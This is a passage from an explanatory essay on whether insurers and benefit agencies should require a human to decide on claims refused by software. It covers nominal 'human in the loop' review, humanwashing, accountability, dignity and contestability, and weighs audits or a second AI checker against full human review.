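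Input's *Lemonade swears it totally isn't using AI for phrenology* pointed to a problem with this promise. While preparing to go public, Lemonade had told investors that its bot resolved about a third of claims by "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". The company replied, as quoted in Mind Matters (2021), that the bot could reject a claim by applying fixed rules, which it said wasn't AI. Its chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, gave Claims Journal examples, such as a loss smaller than the deductible, the amount a customer has to pay before the insurance does.

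The distinction matters because fixed rules are easier to check than a model's judgment. But a company can promise that "AI" never refuses claims while its rule-based software refuses thousands of them without a human reviewer. If someone's policy began on March 1 and the database lists May 1, the bot could apply the rule correctly and wrongly refuse an April claim.

Public anger threatened Lemonade's reputation and got the company to make a clear promise within days, but it didn't give customers any way to check how many claims the bot refused or how many of those refusals were wrong.

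### What customers say they want

The best-known survey is the *2025 Future of Benefits Study* (2025), for which The Hartford, an insurer that sells workplace benefits, polled 701 human resources professionals and 1,000 US workers in March 2025. Among the employers, 76% said they would trust AI to recommend benefits, compared with 35% of the workers. The two groups have different interests, since human resources staff would have fewer questions to answer and workers would have to live with the recommendation.

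The survey also asked workers how they would prefer to file a claim for non-medical benefits, and 48% chose working with a person, 43% ordinary digital tools and 9% AI tools. Slightly more than half therefore preferred not to deal with a person. The result shows more distrust of AI than of automation, but the question was about how to file a claim, not who should decide it.

More recent figures are less negative, though the questions differ. In a 2026 study by the insurer Prudential, 83% of employers were interested in using AI to help workers understand their benefits, and 58% of workers said they would use it (Perry, 2026, *Employers tap AI for benefits, but workers remain cautious*). Only 24% already did (BenefitsPRO, 2026, *Employers want AI benefits support but workers aren't sold yet*). A 2026 study by The Hartford found that 17% of workers had used AI to help choose their benefits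 (Insurance Business, *Gen Z turns to AI for benefits advice as cost pressures mount*). In the same study, 95% of employers preferred digital tools for simple tasks and a person for sensitive ones (Insurance Business, *HR strain and AI adoption are reshaping the US benefits market*).

For retirement advice, people seem to want an adviser who uses AI. PLANADVISER's *Humans, Not AI, Trusted by Participants With Financial Tasks* describes a poll of 4,626 US adults for Northwestern Mutual, which sells insurance and financial advice through human advisers. For retirement plans, 56% trusted people more and 13% trusted AI more. But 47% preferred an adviser who understands and uses AI, while 30% preferred one who doesn't.

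Many customers also seem willing to accept automation for a low price and quick payment. Lemonade, which sells nearly all its policies without an agent, had 3.52 million customers in the fall of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. But most of them haven't yet had a large claim refused, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would want to deal with a person if that happened.

### "Human in the lead"

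The SAS post also quotes Andrea Pohlman of Allianz: "They've stopped using human in the loop. It's human in the lead." According to the post, AI can gather information and recommend what to do, while people remain accountable for important outcomes.

"In the lead" sounds stronger than the old phrase but could describe weaker oversight. A manager who sets a A$500 payment limit and checks a dashboard once a month could reasonably say they are "in the lead", even if nobody has looked at any individual claim.

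Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, also object to the older phrase "in the loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, the operator was part of a real loop, receiving information from sensors and sending instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means only keeping them informed. Companies can benefit from this ambiguity by suggesting that a person has control when that person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues compare the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their products' environmental benefits.

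They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. Their paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure any firm's reviewers, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. But the test is good, and it works equally well for "human in the lead", "human-centered" and similar phrases.

### How a nominal reviewer can help a firm

A firm can benefit from having a human reviewer even if the reviewer changes almost no decisions. For example, a European health insurer that refuses claims by software alone is subject to the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee confirms each refusal, the insurer can argue that the decisions aren't "solely" automated and that these restrictions don't apply.

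If the employee spends ten seconds on each claim, the work takes about 278 hours a year and costs about €11,000 at €40 an hour. Ten minutes per claim would take 16,667 hours and cost about €667,000. If nobody outside the company can tell the difference, the company gets the same legal benefit from the ten-second review at a sixtieth of the cost.

The argument should fail if a regulator or court examines it, given the European guidelines on token human involvement and the *SCHUFA* ruling. Wilson and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they suggest that the GDPR does not protect people affected by decisions with some human involvement. In practice, though, a patient sees only the signed letter and cannot tell that the reviewer spent ten seconds on the decision.

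Other rules can create the same incentive, such as the American state laws that ban AI only as the "sole" basis for a refusal. The EU's now-withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would also have excluded some systems in which a person played a part, according to Wilson and colleagues.

A reviewer in name only can also take the blame for bad decisions. Bellizia and colleagues warn of a growing gap between the employees who must answer for outcomes and those who can influence them. An employee who signs thousands of refusals a week is easy to identify when one is wrong, but the manager who set that pace may not be named in the file.

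This can backfire. Patients have used Cigna's and UnitedHealth's own promises of human review against them in court. Firms that are open about automation avoid that problem. Lemonade publishes the share of claims it automates, and Allianz tells pet owners in its privacy notices when it may handle a claim fully automatically. But a firm that wants to automate refusals has more to gain from pretending that a person made the decision than one that automates payments.

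### What a firm would have to publish

Lemonade and Allianz publicize how many claims they automate and how quickly they pay. Outsiders would need different figures to judge whether the remaining human review works.

| Figure | What it would show | How a firm could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Review times for refusals, including the share under 30 seconds | Whether reviewers had time to open the file | Leaving files open on the screen |
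| Catch rate and false override rate on planted errors | Whether reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones | Planting errors that are easy to spot |
| Reversals on appeal, as a share of all refusals | How often customers got a refusal changed | Settling early with people likely to appeal |
| Errors in a random sample of refusals nobody appealed | How many wrongful refusals remain | Letting the original reviewers do the check |

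An average review time would not be enough. If reviewers spend 10 seconds on 90% of claims and almost an hour on the rest, the average is about six minutes, which makes the reviews look careful. The firm should also publish the number of refusals that no person reviewed, including those based on fixed rules, and let an outside auditor choose the samples and plant the errors.

Few firms are likely to publish their review times and catch rates voluntarily. If a company admitted that its reviewers miss 40% of planted errors, lawyers and competitors could quote the figure against it, even if rivals that published nothing missed 70%. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every insurer, building on the reports that Maryland and Washington already require. Firms may object that publishing details would help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep payment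 thresholds and fraud signals secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold review times or catch rates. Some of the data probably exists already, since Allianz says its managers use dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

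## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision-maker

A firm can work out how much human review is worth paying for. Whether the law should require a person to approve certain decisions, even when a firm or agency would rather automate them, depends on more than cost. Supporters of a requirement have different reasons for wanting a person involved, and the same reviewer may not meet all of them. For example, a doctor may check a file for accuracy without ever hearing from the patient.

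### Facts missing from the data

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she had mistakenly failed an automated background check. The error came to light only because one person looked into it. Huq (2020) retells the story in *A Right to a Human Decision* but argues against such a right. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, describes a social worker who had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, summarize an assessment and noticed that the summary was about "something completely different". Without that check, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

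This argument for human review assumes that relevant facts exist outside the system's data, and that the reviewer will find them and see why they matter. The two stories show that this can happen but not how often, because reviewers who miss a fact rarely have anything to report.

Iakovlev and Liang (2024) tested the argument with a mathematical model in *The Value of Context*. An algorithm sees the same long list of facts about everyone, while a human evaluator sees fewer facts but can choose different ones for each person. The model assumes the best possible conversation, in which the human learns whichever facts help the person most. Even so, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should usually prefer the algorithm once there are enough possible facts. Fourteen can be enough if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%. This is because a small selection is unlikely to change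 the evaluation much when nobody knows in advance which facts matter.

The result may not hold if only a few facts matter or if the person already knows which ones do. This is common in insurance and benefits, where the rules often specify the relevant facts. For example, a patient who is denied an injection for lack of physiotherapy knows which record to point to. The preference can also reverse for someone who fears a very bad evaluation more than they hope for a very good one, because a better-informed evaluator gives more extreme evaluations.

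Unlike the algorithm in this model, a chatbot can ask questions. A system that reads the whole file and asks the claimant for missing information could have much of the human's advantage. The argument for requiring a human would then depend more on facts that someone has to gather in person, such as the state of a flooded kitchen.

### Someone to answer for the decision

People interviewed for *Fault Lines* also wanted a specific person to be accountable when public bodies use AI. Someone who has lost a benefit needs an explanation and a correction, and may want whoever was at fault to face consequences. Software can't be punished or feel responsible, which is an argument for requiring a person to make the decision. This argument depends on that person having real control over the result.

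*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a risk of relying on a human decision-maker. The person nearest to a failure can take the blame for it, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, although a pipe had caused trouble for weeks and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

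In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled its built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

A claims doctor can be in a similar position when a patient complains about a refusal, because the doctor signed it but did not choose the software or the pace of work.

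Elish's work is a strong objection to holding the nearest person responsible for everything, but not to holding someone responsible. The risk of blaming the nearest person unfairly may also be smaller in insurance and benefits than after a crash. Elish notes that the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, did not end up with the blame. They had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Wrongful refusals also tend to come to light slowly, and reporters and investigators mostly blamed Cigna and senior Australian officials rather than junior staff. But a single complaint to an employer or a licensing board gets no such investigation. Elish also studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so the article doesn't show who would lose a lawsuit.

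Green argues that operators should not be completely immune, but that their accountability should depend on whether the system was fit to use and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it. A law could reflect this by requiring the record to name both a reviewer, who would answer for the judgment on the file, and an executive, who would answer for the choice of software, the time allowed for each case and the known error rate.

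### A decision by someone who can listen

Some supporters of requiring a human decision-maker would keep the requirement even if it made decisions no more accurate. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that humans should make the final decision, or at least review it, on matters such as credit, healthcare and access to essential services. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. On this view, being heard by another person is valuable in itself.

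Huq replies that a human process can be humiliating too. A welfare applicant may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. People who already feel stigmatized might find software easier to deal with. Huq concedes that this may not answer someone who believes the state's legitimacy depends on people taking part personally in decisions about them.

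The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, adds that eBay customers who use the company's automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence about automated decisions on public benefits, because losing a dispute over a small purchase is much less serious than losing the money for rent.

The argument from dignity supports giving people a hearing more than it supports having a human approve decisions. A doctor who approves a refusal without speaking to the patient hasn't listened to them, so most laws that require a human reviewer don't give supporters of this argument what they want. A phone call to the patient before the decision would come closer, but it may require new law, since the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* finds a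 right to a human decision hard to connect to any existing human right, including due process.

### Tempering a harsh rule

One argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that a person can make an exception when a rule produces a bad result. If a benefits office closes any application when a form is more than ten days late, software that applies the rule will close the case of a mother who missed the deadline because she was in the hospital. A caseworker with discretion could accept the late form. The argument applies only if the rule was written without such a situation in mind, and if the official has the power to depart from it and uses that power well. Officials often lack that power or don't use it well. In the Dutch childcare scandal, for example, they believed the law required full repayment.

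Officials can also use discretion badly. Green cites research showing that US judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them before trial. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In a benefits office, officials might favor applicants who explain themselves well.

Huq accepts that a learning system needs its goals fully specified and that leaving some of the law's aims open can be useful, but argues that a political system can build in this flexibility elsewhere. Lawmakers could, for example, add an exception for people in the hospital, which would protect everyone in that position rather than only those with a kind caseworker. Human discretion is therefore most useful for circumstances too unusual for anyone to have written an exception. People would still have to decide which exceptions are fair. *Administrative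 Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system settles a moral trade-off and makes the result look neutral.

### One model's error in every case

Even mediocre human reviewers can help a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose three insurers use models that each wrongly refuse life insurance to 5% of healthy applicants. If the models are different and their errors are unrelated, all three insurers refuse only one healthy applicant in 8,000 (0.05³). If the insurers use the same model, they all refuse one in 20. Adding a reviewer at each insurer who independently catches 40% of the errors reduces this to about one in 93 (0.05 × 0.6³).

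In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that organizations can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone. They modeled employers choosing between candidates, but insurers who buy their algorithms from the same supplier could have a similar problem.

The best reply is that independent reviewers are also inconsistent. If one doctor approves a treatment that another refuses, a patient's care depends on which doctor reviews the case. Reviewers who all see the same recommendation, or follow the same instructions as the software, aren't independent, which is why Michigan's staff repeated so many of MiDAS's errors. To gain much from independent review, an organization would need some reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation. People who are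 refused public benefits also usually have no other agency to apply to.

### Accuracy, delay and inconsistency

Opponents of a requirement also appeal to claimants' interests. Huq argues that where either a person or a learning system could do a task, the system will often make fewer errors of both kinds. Huq's example is Flint, Michigan, which stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes under community pressure. The city found far fewer defective pipes when people made the choices instead. Green adds that reviewers have to judge a system that an organization adopted because it outperformed people like them, which can be harder than making the decision themselves. The earlier accuracy calculations showed that a reviewer can correct some mistakes and still add more than they remove.

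This argument depends on evidence that the system is accurate for the cases in question. Robodebt and MiDAS would have failed a test of their accuracy. Huq doesn't defend such systems, and suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets common standards of performance. The proposal is tentative and leaves much of the standard undefined. To use this right, a claimant would also need evidence that usually only the insurer or agency has, so the right would be of little use unless they disclosed it.

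Waiting for a human decision also harms people. The Regulatory Review reports that some claimants already wait years for one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada hoped its drafting system would cut the time needed to rule on an unemployment appeal from three hours to five minutes. If a referee spent another half hour checking each draft, a ruling would take 35 minutes, still 81% less than before. Delay is therefore a good reason to automate the drafting of decisions, but a weaker reason to remove the person who makes them. Under Nevada's plan, the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a draft. This could help it find faults in the model, or discourage referees from disagreeing if they have to justify themselves each time.

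In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents insurers, says time spent on a patchwork of rules leaves less time for getting patients the right care. John Whyte of the American Medical Association replies that insurers already use AI and patients still face delays.

The last of these objections is that human decisions vary, as the insurance underwriters' widely different prices showed, and can be biased. An organization can test software on thousands of cases and correct a bias more easily than it can retrain thousands of people. Amsterdam's correction, however, worked in tests but then produced a different bias on real applications. Solove and Matsumi add that flaws in human decisions don't by themselves justify handing those decisions to machines.

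### When a signature protects a bad system

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state insurance bills and laws he had seen require a human to sign off on AI decisions but don't specify what that means or how much review is enough. People also tend to become lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. His criticism applies less to some of the newer laws, since Washington's lists what the reviewer must consider and Utah's requires independent medical judgment. Still, an insurer could formally meet either requirement without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

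Green found the same weakness in a survey of 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven gives a standard for judging whether oversight is meaningful. Green argues that these policies can do harm by making officials and the public comfortable with systems they would otherwise question.

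*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, is Green's clearest example. The state's supreme court had doubts about a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and a score meant to improve sentences must change some of them.

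Wilson and colleagues criticize the same false comfort as "humanwashing". They want researchers to watch reviewers at work and record what the reviewers can see, when they can step in and how often they override the AI. A company's assurance that it doesn't use AI at all is equally incomplete. In early 2026, Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Like Lemonade's promise about its claims bot, this leaves out refusals that start with fixed-rule software.

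Dropping the requirement for a human decision-maker wouldn't necessarily remove a bad system. An insurer might keep the same software and save the cost of the reviewer. Promises of human review have also given patients something to enforce in court. The case against the requirement is strongest when lawmakers accept a reviewer's signature in place of evidence that the system works.

### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

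Green's alternative would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in a written report and win approval from the public or an elected body before using it. This resembles what Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The report would also have to show that the algorithm doesn't violate basic rights. Researchers could test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the work. Green's models for the approval stage include a Massachusetts city whose council votes on new surveillance technology, and the federal process in which agencies publish proposed rules and respond to comments.

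How much people should then be involved depends on the system and the decision.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **System is not trustworthy** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **System is trustworthy** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

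Checking whether a verified income is below a limit needs little discretion, so a well-tested system could do it almost alone, but deciding whether someone had a good reason to leave a job needs much more discretion.

The proposal mostly adds to case review rather than replacing it. Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight", and people remain the main decision-makers in three of the four boxes. But an agency could no longer justify a system solely by having people review its decisions. Too much human involvement could also make a trustworthy system worse.

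A small agency may struggle to pay for these trials, and a supplier may replace the model soon after the public approves it. Green asks for continued monitoring, but a major update would probably need new tests as well. Private insurers do not face a public vote, although a state insurance regulator could approve their systems instead.

### Room to contest the decision

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Most of the debate is about the reviewer instead, but a benefits office could have excellent caseworkers and still give applicants no way to say that it has misunderstood their situation.

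Ji writes mainly about major life choices, and the argument fits retirement well. A client who sees an 87% chance that their savings will last may treat retiring at 62 as settled without considering part-time work or what they want from the next 20 years. The client still formally makes the choice, but the software has largely determined which options seem realistic. Ji wants AI systems to disclose the limits of prediction, and wants someone to repair the harm when the systems' guidance fails. The paper is philosophical and doesn't measure how often people's choices narrow in this way.

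People need more than an explanation to contest a decision. An agency might tell a man that he would have qualified if his income had been $200 lower, but he still wouldn't know whether it counted his income correctly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone don't satisfy the GDPR's right to contest, and that automating a decision may be questionable if the organization can't properly support a challenge to it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want both an individual right to contest and rules for whole systems. An individual right would help people correct the record only if they know about the decision and have the energy to fight it.

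### Middle positions

Several arrangements keep people involved without requiring one to approve every decision. Each answers some of the objections.

| Arrangement | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A human on request | Delay and cost in undisputed cases, and no hearing for people who want one | Many people won't ask, and the harm may come first |
| Review of adverse decisions only | Delay and cost for people who get what they asked for, and missing facts in refusals | Poor review, and delays that never become refusals |
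| Audits of whole systems | Bias, inconsistency and errors repeated across many cases | Nobody hears the individual, and harm comes to light late |
| A second AI as checker | Cost, and too little time for each file | Both systems may make the same error, and neither can answer for it |

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) illustrates the right to human review on request with the example of an insurance applicant who can phone and ask a person to reconsider an automated decision. This right lets people who want to be heard speak to a person, without requiring it of those who would rather not. Green objects that people must act after a decision has already harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage support this objection. The right would be stronger if people were offered human review before the decision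 took effect and kept any existing benefit in the meantime.

Under a simple rule in *AllotNet* (2026), a humanitarian aid tool needs human review only for adverse decisions. The system can queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule prevents automatic refusals but not long delays, so it also needs a time limit and enough staff to meet it without rushing.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right "has failed on all counts" and explores ways to involve people before, after and above the loop. Audits are one way to involve people above the loop. They can reveal a pattern that no caseworker would see, but they do little for a family that lost its food aid months earlier because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, people who watch only overall performance notice harm to individuals late.

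A second AI could check recommended refusals for errors first, so that people review only the ones it flags. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that courts and Congress could use AI as a cheap source of expertise when they check an agency's decisions, and an insurer could check its own refusals in a similar way. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommended refusals are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of those along with 5% of the correct ones. Staff would then have 875 files to read instead of 10,000, and could spend about 45 minutes on each instead of four. But no one would review the 100 wrongful refusals that the checker missed, and this would break any law that requires a person to review every refusal.

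If both systems misread the same scanned records, the checker might flag only 30% of the errors and miss 350. An insurer should therefore test the two together on planted errors, and still have people read a random sample of the files that neither system flagged.
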